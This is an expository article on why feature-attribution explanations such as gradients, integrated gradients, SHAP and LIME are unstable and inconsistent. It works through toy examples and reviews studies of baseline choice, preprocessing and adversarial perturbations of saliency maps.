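# The instability and inconsistency of feature-attribution explanations

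## What feature attributions compute and how they can vary

A feature attribution gives each input feature of a machine-learning model a score for its contribution to a single prediction. A bank's model, for example, might use an applicant's income, debts and years in employment to estimate the probability of default. An attribution for one applicant would give each of these features a number, positive if the feature raised the probability and negative if it lowered it. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and researchers usually draw the scores as a heatmap over the picture, called a saliency map. The best-known methods are gradient-based saliency maps, LIME and SHAP. They belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the predictions of complex models understandable to people.

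People use attributions to check whether a model is right for the right reasons. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, where they examined a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, but for one such post the high-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had picked up a quirk of the dataset.

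An inference like that depends on reliable scores. If a second run, a slightly different post or another method would have produced a different list, it is no longer clear that "Posting" was responsible. Researchers have since found that attributions do change in these ways. Instability means that an attribution changes greatly after a small change to the input, a repeated run or a retraining, even though the prediction stays nearly the same. Inconsistency means that different methods or settings give conflicting attributions for the same prediction. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) makes much the same distinction between "unstable" and "incompatible" explanations.

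### Gradients and baselines

Write the model as a function f that takes an input x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) and returns one number f(x), such as the probability of a class. An attribution method takes the model and the input and returns n scores, φ₁ to φₙ. A model with two features is enough to make the methods part company:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂, at the input (2, 3), where the prediction is 6.

If x₁ is hours worked and x₂ is hourly pay, then working two hours at three dollars an hour earns six dollars. How much of that is due to the hours?

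One candidate is the gradient, the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ. Each is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. Here ∂f/∂x₁ = x₂ = 3 and ∂f/∂x₂ = x₁ = 2, so the gradient is (3, 2). An extra hour is therefore worth more than an extra dollar of hourly pay. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early kind of saliency map that used only the gradient. For a colour image, the map showed the largest absolute gradient among the three colour channels at each pixel.

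A rate of change is not yet a contribution. With linear models, practitioners regularly multiply each coefficient by the feature's value, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the same product a reasonable starting point for deep networks. This is gradient times input:

φᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

In the example, it gives (2 × 3, 3 × 2) = (6, 6). These scores add up to 12, twice the six dollars being divided.

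A worse fault of gradients is that they can be zero for a feature that raised the output. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the one-feature function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, even though only x could have raised the output.

Raised it compared with what? With its level at x = 0. Sundararajan and colleagues made that comparison part of the definition. They attribute a prediction relative to a baseline x′, a reference input against which contributions are counted, and they ask for completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs:

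φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

Their own method, integrated gradients, has this property. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies the average by the distance each feature has travelled:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The variable α marks the position on the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With the baseline (0, 0), the line runs through the points (2α, 3α). The derivative with respect to x₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5 along the line, so the attribution to x₁ is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The derivative with respect to x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, so the attribution to x₂ is 3 × 1 = 3. The two attributions add up to 6. For a real network, a program replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are enough to approximate the integral within 5%, and they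 advise developers to check the total against completeness.

The baseline doesn't have to be (0, 0). If it is (1, 1), one hour at one dollar, the line runs through (1 + α, 1 + 2α). The scores are now 1 × 2 = 2 and 2 × 1.5 = 3, which add up to 5, the difference between 6 and 1. Pay now scores higher than hours because it rose further from its baseline. If the baseline is (2, 0), the same two hours without pay, x₁ never changes and the attribution is (0, 6).

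For image models, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline because they think a baseline should convey a complete absence of signal. Sarpong and Commey (2026) object in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics of these methods, that black pixels are themselves features. Under the formula, a pixel that is black in the input has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so it gets a score of zero even if the classifier depends on its being black.

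### Shapley values and LIME

The methods described so far require access to the model's internals because they propagate derivatives back through the network. Other methods only feed the model altered inputs and record the outputs, so they work on any model, including one available only through a web interface.

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players. Applied to a model, it is a feature's average marginal contribution over all orders in which the features can be switched, one at a time, from their baseline values to their actual values. From a baseline of (0, 0), switching hours first adds nothing, since f(2, 0) = 0, and switching pay then adds 6. In the opposite order, pay adds nothing and hours add 6, so each feature averages 3. From a baseline of (1, 1), switching hours first adds 1 and pay then adds 4, while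 switching pay first adds 2 and hours then add 3. Hours average (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and pay averages (4 + 2)/2 = 3.

In general, let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S count as present. Then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Completeness holds automatically. The price is 2ⁿ values of v, which Sarpong and Commey regard as generally out of reach beyond 20 features.

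The formula does not specify the model's output when a feature is "absent". Sarpong and Commey list three usual conventions: substitute the value from one baseline, average over many reference inputs, or take the expected output given the features that are present. These can produce very different attributions. Suppose a model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, and the two are always equal in the data. Under the third convention, x₂ receives half the credit for a prediction because knowing x₂ is as good as knowing x₁, while under the other two it receives none.

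LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, also works from altered copies of the input. It draws random copies in which some features are switched off (words removed from a text, patches of an image greyed out), queries the model on each, and fits a linear function g to the outputs, with more weight on the copies nearest the original. The coefficients of g are the attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues choose g to minimise

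Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where the sum runs over the sampled copies z, D is a measure of distance, and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls off. A cap on the number of non-zero coefficients keeps the list short enough to read.

The pay example has four copies, (2, 3), (2, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 0), with outputs 6, 0, 0 and 0. No linear function fits all four, so the result is a compromise that depends on the weights, and therefore on σ, which the user picks. If each copy enters once, D is straight-line distance and g has a constant term, the scores are (3, 3) for a very large σ and about (4.4, 3.7) for σ = 3, and they approach (6, 6) as σ shrinks towards zero.

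There is one set of weights for which such a regression returns the Shapley values, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP. A copy with k of its n features switched on gets a weight proportional to

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. For k = 0 and k = n the weight is infinite, which forces the fit through the baseline and the original input exactly and so secures completeness. KernelSHAP is this regression, run on a sample of the copies when there are too many to use them all. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, treat it as one case of a general recipe: choose a class of simple functions, a distribution of altered inputs and a measure of error, then fit. Not every member of the SHAP family is confined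 to queries. TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for models made of decision trees, and it is fast because it uses the structure of the trees.

| Method | Access to the model | Baseline | Hours (x₁) | Pay (x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | internals | none | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | internals | none | 6 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | internals | (0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | internals | (1, 1) | 2 | 3 |
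| Shapley values | queries | (0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley values | queries | (1, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| LIME, σ = 3 | queries | (0, 0) | 4.4 | 3.7 |

Hours rank first in two rows, pay ranks first in two, and the other three are ties. The table contains no arithmetic errors. Sarpong and Commey call this "disagreement without error" when they work through the same function at a different point.

### Five things that can change while the prediction stays put

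The encoding of the input is the source of variation that is easiest to overlook. Suppose a programmer stores only the hours beyond the first, so that 2 becomes 1, and adds the missing hour back inside the model. The predictions and the gradient stay the same, but gradient times input drops from (6, 6) to (3, 6) because the gradient for hours is now multiplied by 1 instead of 2. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) did the equivalent with images in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. They proposed a requirement called input invariance, which says that an attribution should respond to a transformation of the input only as the model does.

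A small change in the input can change the attribution sharply. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) returns the smaller of its two features, so its output is 3 at both (3, 3.01) and (3.01, 3). Between these points, the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and integrated gradients with a zero baseline change from (3, 0) to (0, 3), while the Shapley values stay at (1.5, 1.5). Many neural networks compute functions made of flat pieces joined at creases, and their gradients can jump in this way at any crease. A local Lipschitz estimate measures such jumps by the largest ratio, near an input, of the change in the attribution to the change in the input. The jumps are not necessarily the method's fault. The gradient at (3, 3.01) is accurate, because a small change in x₁ changes the output there and a small change in x₂ does not. Bove and colleagues report that some researchers blame instability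 on the explanation method, while others blame it on models whose behaviour varies abruptly, in which case a faithful attribution has to vary too.

Methods that draw random copies can return different scores for the same input and model. If a run of LIME on the pay example draws (2, 3), (2, 0) and (0, 0) but misses (0, 3), the linear fit is exact and the scores are (0, 6). A run that misses (2, 0) instead gives (6, 0). Real runs use far more copies, 5,000 in one timing from Ribeiro and colleagues, but an image cut into 50 patches has about 10¹⁵ on-and-off versions. Ribeiro's team considered LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because distant copies get little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this, arguing that fitting a LIME explanation involves several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Plain gradients and integrated gradients involve no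 random draw, so they do not vary in this way.

The trained model can also change. Training a network usually starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same data can produce different models with the same accuracy. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every record, the functions 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂ give the same prediction for every record, yet their gradients are (2, 0) and (1, 1). The attributions differ because the models differ, although no test of their predictions on that data could reveal the difference. Sundararajan and colleagues require a method to give identical scores to two networks with equal outputs on all possible inputs, a condition they call implementation invariance. The condition does not apply here because the two functions agree only where x₁ = x₂.

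The last source of variation is the method and its settings, such as the baseline and kernel width. Integrated gradients and Shapley values gave the same scores throughout the pay example, but they can differ. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients assign the whole output to x₁, because it is the smaller feature all along the line from the baseline to the input, while Shapley values assign half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues gave this example while arguing for integrated gradients, but still found it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other."

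### Why there is usually no right answer to check against

Nobody can look up the true attribution for a deep network to see which method found it. As Kindermans and colleagues explain, knowing the true contributions would require full insight into how the network reaches its decision, and people use attribution methods because they lack that insight.

The pay example suggests that opacity is not the only reason attributions are ambiguous. The formula x₁ · x₂ is fully visible, yet the share due to the hours has no single value. Wang and colleagues point out that there are as many unknown scores as features but only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many lists of scores fit. Completeness narrows the options but still allows (3, 3), (0, 6) and (6, 0), which all add up to 6. For a purely additive model such as 2x₁ + 5x₂, integrated gradients and Shapley values agree if they use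 the same baseline, because both return the coefficient times the change in the feature. Much of the ambiguity comes from features that act jointly, and joint action is a large part of why people use complex models.

One way to test an attribution is to remove the features with the highest scores and see whether the output falls. The result is hard to interpret, because a photograph with parts removed is an off-data input, unlike those the model meets in use, and the output may fall for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate the effects of altering the data, flaws in the model and flaws in the attribution method. They therefore turned to axioms, which are properties such as completeness that any acceptable method ought to have. Axioms rule out some methods, but satisfying them does not prove that a method is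 sound. Wang and colleagues caution that a method may satisfy the accepted axioms without producing meaningful or useful explanations.

Researchers can sometimes create a ground truth for testing attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol for text classifiers in which experimenters plant a shortcut word in the training data, verify that the trained model relies on it, and check whether an attribution method ranks that word near the top. This is a fair test of whether a method can find a planted shortcut, but it is harder to tell how well the method works when a model relies on subtler patterns that nobody planted.

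Sarpong and Commey argue that a score which depends on the baseline is working correctly, unless the researcher conceals the baseline or presents the result as the only possible one. That seems right for the pay example, since anyone who picks (1, 1) can say what comparison they have in mind. It is less reassuring to a doctor looking at a heatmap, who probably never wanted to know how a scan differs from an all-black image. Sarpong and Commey do, however, count it as instability of the method itself when one method, with the same baseline and the same number of samples, ranks the features differently on a second run.

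The main critiques appeared within about five years. Kindermans and colleagues published theirs in 2017, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola in 2018, and Ghorbani, Abid and Zou in 2019. Bhatt and colleagues published one in 2020, as did Leavitt and Morcos, and Slack and colleagues published theirs in 2020 and 2021. In 2022, Krishna and colleagues studied what they named the disagreement problem, the tendency of different methods to explain the same prediction differently.

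## Kindermans and colleagues: shifting the input without changing the prediction

The earliest of these critiques began as a 2017 workshop paper at NIPS, a machine-learning conference. Kindermans and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain and TU Berlin, added a constant to every input value, a common step in preparing data, and adjusted a neural network so that the constant could not affect its predictions. Several well-known attribution methods still gave different scores for the original and shifted inputs.

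### A shift that the network cancels

A neuron in the first layer of a network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. For an input vector x, a weight vector w and a bias b, the result is z = w · x + b. The neuron applies a nonlinear function to z and passes the output on, so the later layers depend on x only through the first-layer values of z.

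Now add the same vector m to every input in the dataset, and replace each first-layer bias b with b − w · m. The neuron's new value is

z′ = w · (x + m) + (b − w · m) = w · x + b = z

Every first-layer value is the same as before, so every later activation and the output are the same too. The gradient does not change either, because a small change in an input changes z at the rate w in both networks, and the networks are identical from z onwards. Nobody has to train the second network, since it can be calculated from the first.

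Kindermans and colleagues argue that the attribution should then stay the same, because the shift contributed nothing to the prediction. This applies their requirement of input invariance to a very simple transformation.

A linear model with two features is enough to violate it. Let w = (2, −1) and b = 0, and take the input x = (0.5, 0.2). The output is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8, and gradient times input gives the scores (1.0, −0.2). Shifting the input by m = (−1, −1) changes it to (−0.5, −0.8). Since w · m = −1, the new bias is 1, and the output is −1.0 + 0.8 + 1 = 0.8, as before. But gradient times input now gives (−1.0, 0.8). The first feature, which seemed to raise the output, now seems to lower it, and the second feature's score has changed from negative to positive.

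### Results by method

Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 1,024 units each on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Pixel values ran from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that the values ran from −1 to 0, and made a second network by correcting the first one's biases to compensate. Both networks classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. The researchers compared the two networks' heatmaps to see whether they matched. A second test, described below, added a checkerboard pattern to every image.

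| Method | Every pixel shifted by −1 | Checkerboard added |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation, PatternNet | same | same, since the weights are the same |
| Gradient times input | different | different |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | different | different |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | different | different |
| Integrated gradients, black-image baseline | same | different |
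| PatternAttribution | same | same |

The methods in the top row depend on the input values only through the network's activations, which the shift does not change. Guided backpropagation and PatternNet are designed to isolate the input patterns that stimulate neurons in higher layers, and they compute their heatmaps from weights that the two networks share.

As in the linear model, gradient times input fails because it multiplies an unchanged gradient by a changed input. On MNIST, the black background has the value 0 in the first encoding, so it gets a score of 0. In the second encoding, the fully white strokes of the digit have the value 0 and get that score instead.

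Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network, dividing it at each neuron among that neuron's inputs in proportion to wᵢxᵢ. In the linear model, the rule as Kindermans and colleagues write it gives attributions of (1.0, −0.2) before the shift and (4.0, −3.2) after it. Both pairs add up to 0.8, so checking the total would not reveal the change.

For integrated gradients, the result depends on the baseline. An all-zero baseline stays fixed when the data shift, so the difference between input and baseline changes, and the heatmap changes with it. The black baseline in the experiment was filled with the lowest pixel value in the dataset, measured after the shift. That value was 0 for the first network and −1 for the second, so the baseline moved with the data and the heatmaps matched.

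PatternAttribution, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation, sets its reference point from the covariance between a neuron's inputs and its output. Adding a constant to a variable does not change its covariance with anything, so the method compensates for the shift. SmoothGrad, which averages the heatmaps of many noisy copies of an image, passed the test when the underlying method passed and failed otherwise.

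Passing this test doesn't show much, because a method that returned the same heatmap for every image would pass. Guided backpropagation does badly on a different test, in which experimenters replace the network's weights with random numbers and check that the heatmap changes substantially. Sarpong and Commey list guided backpropagation among the methods that fail this second test.

### The checkerboard and the cat

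The black image passed the first test only because the shift was the same at every pixel. It has the same value everywhere, so it cannot match a shift that varies from pixel to pixel.

The linear model shows the effect if we treat its features as pixels. Shifting only the first pixel, with m = (−1, 0), changes the input to (−0.5, 0.2), and a new bias of 2 keeps the output at 0.8. The first pixel now ranges from −1 to 0 and the second still ranges from 0 to 1, so the lowest value in the dataset is −1 and the "black" baseline is (−1, −1). Integrated gradients then give (1.0, −1.2), whereas a black baseline in the original encoding gave (1.0, −0.2). The second pixel goes from a minor influence to the larger of the two. In the original encoding, the new baseline would be (0, −1), which makes its second pixel darker than black.

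When Kindermans and colleagues added an image of a checkerboard to every digit and corrected the biases, the checkerboard showed up in the heatmaps of gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients with either baseline. They then went further and chose the shift to produce a heatmap of their own design. If s is the list of scores they want gradient times input to return for one particular image x, the shift they need is

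m = s / (∂f/∂x) − x

with the division carried out pixel by pixel. The shifted image is then s / (∂f/∂x), and multiplying it by the gradient gives s. In the linear model, a person who wants the scores (3, 0) can add m = (1, −0.2) to the data and set the bias to −2.2. The output is still 0.8.

They used a hand-drawn cat for s. They limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 at each pixel so that the digit stayed visible, because without the limit the heatmap would have shown only the cat. Although they had derived the shift for gradient times input, the cat also appeared under layer-wise relevance propagation and under integrated gradients with both baselines, but again not under PatternAttribution.

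This attack is a little contrived, because the attacker must control both the preprocessing and the network. Kindermans and colleagues also grant that anyone would notice a cat in the heatmap. They are more concerned about unintentional misrepresentation, and about language and audio models, where a wrong attribution can't be recognized by eye.

### Moving the baseline with the data

A good defence against these criticisms is that a vector of zeros represents a black image in the first MNIST encoding and a white image in the second. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline therefore compares the digit with a different image for each network, so we should expect the scores to differ. The zero baseline also changes meaning in the linear model. After the shift by (−1, −1), the point (0, 0) corresponds to (1, 1) in the original encoding, where the output is 1. The scores (−1.0, 0.8) add up to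 −0.2, which is 0.8 − 1. They are correct for a comparison with (1, 1), but the user probably did not intend that comparison.

Shifting the baseline by the same vector fixes this. With the baseline at (−1, −1), the differences from the baseline are again 0.5 and 0.2, and the scores return to (1.0, −0.2). This works for any constant vector m, including the checkerboard and cat images, because (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′.

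The formal version of this defence is older than the critique. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) proved that a class of methods satisfies a property called affine scale invariance. The class includes the Aumann–Shapley method from economics, on which integrated gradients is based. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) restated the property for machine learning in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. If a feature xᵢ becomes c · xᵢ + d, the model is adjusted to match, and the baseline changes in the same way as the input, then the scores must stay the same. For example, a temperature should get the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Integrated gradients satisfies this property because d cancels when the baseline is subtracted from the input, while c multiplies that difference by c and divides the gradient by c.

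The disagreement is over whether the baseline should shift with the input. Sundararajan and Najmi's axiom requires it to, while Kindermans and colleagues keep the baseline at zero and count the changed heatmap as a failure. They concede that normalising the data to undo the shift would have restored agreement for many of the methods, but they call this far from a systematic treatment because other transformations would need other repairs.

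The same remedy follows from treating the preprocessing as part of the model. The shift and the second network together compute the same function of the raw image as the first network. Gradient times input, computed with respect to the raw pixels, therefore gives the same scores for both, and so do integrated gradients with a baseline specified in raw pixels.

The defence seems right about integrated gradients, since the experiment does not show that the method misdescribes either network. The defence also suggests that input invariance is too strong a requirement if it must hold for every transformation, as Kindermans and colleagues hoped it would in future methods. The plain gradient passes their test, yet it changes with the units of measurement. In the earlier example of a worker's pay, the gradient for hours was 3, or three dollars an hour. If a programmer stores the time in minutes,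 the gradient becomes 0.05, or five cents a minute, while gradient times input stays at 6. Both gradients are correct, but the change of units could alter a ranking of features by gradient.

One way to narrow the requirement is to start with input changes that don't affect the model's prediction. The 2023 paper *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* does this for symmetries. If a model has a certain symmetry, transforming the input by that symmetry should transform the saliency map in the same way. The paper proposes metrics for how far a method falls short of this. Unlike the MNIST experiment, this test needs only one network.

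### Defaults and undocumented preprocessing

Shifting the baseline is easy for someone who knows that there is a baseline and that somebody has shifted the data, but a user may not know either.

Gradient times input has no baseline setting. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, published the same year as the critique, points out that this method and layer-wise relevance propagation can both be read as implicitly using a baseline of zero. In practice, whoever chose the input encoding also chose the baseline, perhaps to speed up training and without considering explanations. The paper calls zero the canonical choice and considers it reasonable, because a network's output there is often near zero, but still arbitrary.

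Many users who can choose the baseline seem to leave it at zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an interactive article about integrated gradients, describes an all-zeros baseline as common practice and gives a medical example of a problem this can cause. Suppose a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient arrives with a level of 0, which would be fatal. With a zero baseline, blood sugar gets a score of 0 in the explanation of the patient's risk, just as a black pixel does against a black baseline.

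The meaning of a zero baseline also depends on preprocessing. If the software subtracts the average image from each input, a vector of zeros represents the average image. If it rescales pixels to run from −1 to 1, zero is mid-grey. A reader who sees only the heatmap and the words "zero baseline" cannot tell which image the input was compared with. Sarpong and Commey ask authors to say whether their baseline was zero, a mean, a blurred image or something else, but this is useful only if authors also describe how the input was encoded.

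This part of the critique still holds despite the defence, and I think it matters more in practice. It concerns how people apply attribution methods, and better documentation would address most of it.

### Choosing a baseline

Documentation does not settle which baseline to use. Kindermans and colleagues illustrated the problem with a larger network, VGG16, and photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They kept the data unchanged and varied only the baseline, and the heatmaps for the same photograph visibly differed.

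Input invariance rules out baselines that stay fixed when the data shift, but it gives no basis for choosing among the rest. An average image, computed pixel by pixel over the dataset, meets the requirement because adding a constant shift to every image shifts the average by the same amount. The checkerboard and the cat, which made the black image fail as a baseline, therefore don't affect it. A pixel-by-pixel median also meets the requirement, as does a photograph picked from the training set.

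Sarpong and Commey report earlier findings that changing the baseline from zero to the mean can flip the sign of the integrated gradients score for most features, even when the model and input stay the same. They conclude that a zero baseline is almost always wrong for images and recommend a blurred or average image instead of the black image originally suggested for the method.

The alternatives also have drawbacks, several of which *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes. The valid image farthest from the input avoids the black baseline's problem of hiding pixels of one colour, but it contains a lot of information about the input, so it hardly represents missing information. A blurred copy favours fine detail because blurring barely changes pixels that resemble their neighbours. An image of random noise matches the input at some pixels by chance, and those pixels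 then get too little credit. Averaging over many random baselines removes these chance effects, but the user then has to choose the distribution to draw from. This largely postpones the problem of choosing a baseline, a concern the article raises.

Several researchers have looked for a principle for choosing a baseline, usually that it should be uninformative or neutral. *Best of both worlds* (2021), a paper on explaining models through human-understandable concepts, calls this property fuzzy and lists five versions of it: a black image, a white one, noise, the average image and the median image. Its main results mostly use the white one. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) compared common baselines for tabular data across four attribution methods and found that the choice could have a "dramatic impact" on how well the attributions picked out discriminative features. Some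 baselines rarely did so at all, but ruling out bad baselines is easier than identifying a best one.

Perhaps a neutral image could be derived from the network itself. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) explores this for nine ImageNet classifiers by constructing, for each, an image that produces as little activity as possible in the next-to-last layer. The images differ considerably depending on the network's architecture, its training data and how its developers altered the training images. An image that is neutral for one classifier may therefore have content for another, so two developers who both use a black image may not be making the same comparison, even if their preprocessing is identical.

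Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, define a neutral baseline by the model's output. They credit the 2017 critique with showing that a zero baseline is unreliable, but object that it gave no clear guidance on what to use instead, and they think nobody has yet found a general solution. They propose taking the baseline from the decision boundary, the set of inputs for which the classifier scores the classes equally. An algorithm searches for points on the boundary and picks one for each input according to a fixed criterion. Under a compensated shift, the boundary moves with the data, because each shifted input keeps its original output.

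That definition is attractive for a doctor who wants to know what tips a patient from "healthy" to "ill". Morasso and colleagues particularly want the sign of a score to have a clear meaning, such as whether a larger hippocampus pushes the classification towards health or disease. But they tested the method only on synthetic data. Each patient also gets a separate baseline, so a score of 0.3 for one and 0.1 for another are measured from different starting points, which makes patients harder to compare. And a scan can be perfectly ambiguous between two diagnoses while still being full of detail, so ambiguity doesn't imply the absence of a signal.

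There may be no general rule for choosing a baseline because people want different comparisons. A loan applicant might want to know why the bank refused her but accepted someone similar, while the bank's auditor might want to know how she differs from the average applicant, so they would use different baselines.

### Preprocessing that the model does not cancel

The corrected biases reverse the constant shift exactly, but much of the preprocessing in real pipelines loses information. A common example is discretization, which replaces exact values with bands, such as ten-year age groups.

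Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured how this affects KernelSHAP and LIME. The study builds on a 2025 finding by Hwang and colleagues that choices of this kind can change SHAP scores even when the classifier is fixed. Patel trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, on 1994 US census records to estimate the probability that a person earns more than $50,000. Patel then kept the forest fixed and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a band, using three, five or ten bands of either equal width or roughly equal numbers of people. Patel explained the predictions for the same 120 people in each of these six conditions.

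Patel measured the noise from random sampling by rerunning each method with nothing else changed, and used it as a baseline. KernelSHAP's score for age moved by more than this noise in all six conditions, and the median ratio of movement to noise ranged from 2.4 to 59. The order of the features hardly changed. In every condition, the median rank correlation with the original order was at least 0.979 (1 means an identical order), and the median overlap between the top three features before and after was complete.

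The figure of 59 overstates the problem because the noise was tiny. It comes from the coarsest setting, three bands of equal width, where the score for age moved by a median of 0.0215, or about two percentage points of predicted probability, compared with noise of 0.00036. Still, two points is about 5% of the total size of all the scores, which could matter to someone comparing the contribution of age with that of occupation. Someone who only wants the three most important features would usually notice no difference.

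LIME's score for age exceeded its noise in only two of the six conditions, both with three bands. LIME was also several times noisier than KernelSHAP, and Patel does not conclude that LIME is the more robust method. A linear fit across several bands may smooth out the steps that the banding creates.

Unlike a pure shift, this design changes the input without a compensating change in the forest. With three bands of equal width, everyone under about 41 gets the age 29.2, so the forest can no longer distinguish a person of 20 from one of 40. The predicted class changed for 0.8% to 5.8% of people, depending on the condition, and many probabilities moved without crossing the threshold. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the model separates high earners from the rest, fell only slightly, from 0.9138 to 0.9097 at worst.

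KernelSHAP mixes the features of the person being explained with those of background records. Patel also shows that rounding the ages after mixing gives the same result as rounding them before, so explaining the forest with the banding step in front of it is identical to explaining the original forest for a person with a rounded age, against background records with rounded ages. At least some of the movement in the scores therefore accurately reflects the forest receiving a different input. Consistent with this, KernelSHAP's scores tended to move more for people whose predicted probability moved more, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.76 across the six conditions.

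By the same reasoning, however, a compensated shift does not change KernelSHAP's scores. If an engineer adds a constant to the person's record and to all the background records, and corrects the model's biases, every mixed record produces the same output as before. The census experiment lacks this kind of control. Patel acknowledges that isolating the explainer's own contribution would take a manipulation that provably leaves the model's output unchanged, and that discretization is not one. The study also covers only one feature, one dataset and one type of model, so its ratios should not be applied to other settings.

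It did reveal a default similar to the zero baseline. The standard LIME software sorts every continuous feature into quartiles before fitting its linear model, unless the user turns the option off. Patel had to turn it off because LIME would otherwise have grouped the ages into bands even in the condition that was supposed to use exact ages.

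## Nearly identical inputs with different explanations

Kindermans and colleagues re-encoded every image and corrected the network to match. A more direct test keeps the network fixed and slightly alters a single input. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for alterations to photographs that were too small to see. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, turned the test into a measurement that works for tabular data as well as images. Both papers reported large changes in attributions when predictions barely changed. Both also gave reasons to think that the attribution method does not always cause this instability.

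### A search for changes that nobody can see

Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, had labelled correctly. For each one they computed attribution maps using the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation, compares each neuron's activation on the input with its activation on a reference image and passes the differences back to the pixels. The researchers took absolute values and divided each map by its total, so that making a whole map brighter or dimmer would not count as a change.

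They then looked for an alteration δ that solves

maximise D(φ(x), φ(x + δ)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i and the same predicted class

where φ(x) is the attribution and D measures how far two attributions differ. One choice of D, the top-k attack, drains score from the k pixels that originally ranked highest. The other, the mass-centre attack, pushes the map's centre of mass (the average pixel position, weighted by score) as far as it will go. Each attack takes 300 small steps in whichever direction increases D, trims any pixel that has moved by more than ε, and keeps the most damaging version that still has the original label.

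SqueezeNet's gradient is constant between creases, so it gives the search no direction to follow. Ghorbani's team therefore ran the search on a copy of the network with rounded creases, then tested the resulting images on the original.

As a control, they randomly raised or lowered each pixel's value by exactly ε. They compared the maps from before and after each change by the rank correlation between all pixel scores and by the overlap between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels.

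Random noise alone disturbed the maps. At ε = 8, about 3% of the usual pixel range of 0 to 255, fewer than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels on average stayed in the top 1,000 for all three methods. The deliberate attacks changed the maps far more on both measures, and their effect was significant even at ε = 2. Integrated gradients was the most robust to both noise and attacks, but it was still vulnerable.

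For comparison with the 30% figure, two unrelated rankings of the roughly 50,000 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph would share only about 2% of their top 1,000. A pixel can also drop out of the top 1,000 because a neighbour now scores higher, which no viewer of a heatmap would notice. Ghorbani and colleagues observed that random noise did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps, although small pockets of high scores appeared and disappeared. They found that the movement of a map's centre of mass matched people's impression of change better than either of their main measures did. So ordinary noise is a serious problem for someone who relies on individual pixels, but a much smaller one for someone who only wants to know which object the classifier responded to.

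Deliberate changes to the input can also mislead the second person. In one demonstration, SqueezeNet correctly labelled a photograph as a trailer truck. Altering the photograph with ε = 8 moved the focus of all three maps to a cloud above the truck.

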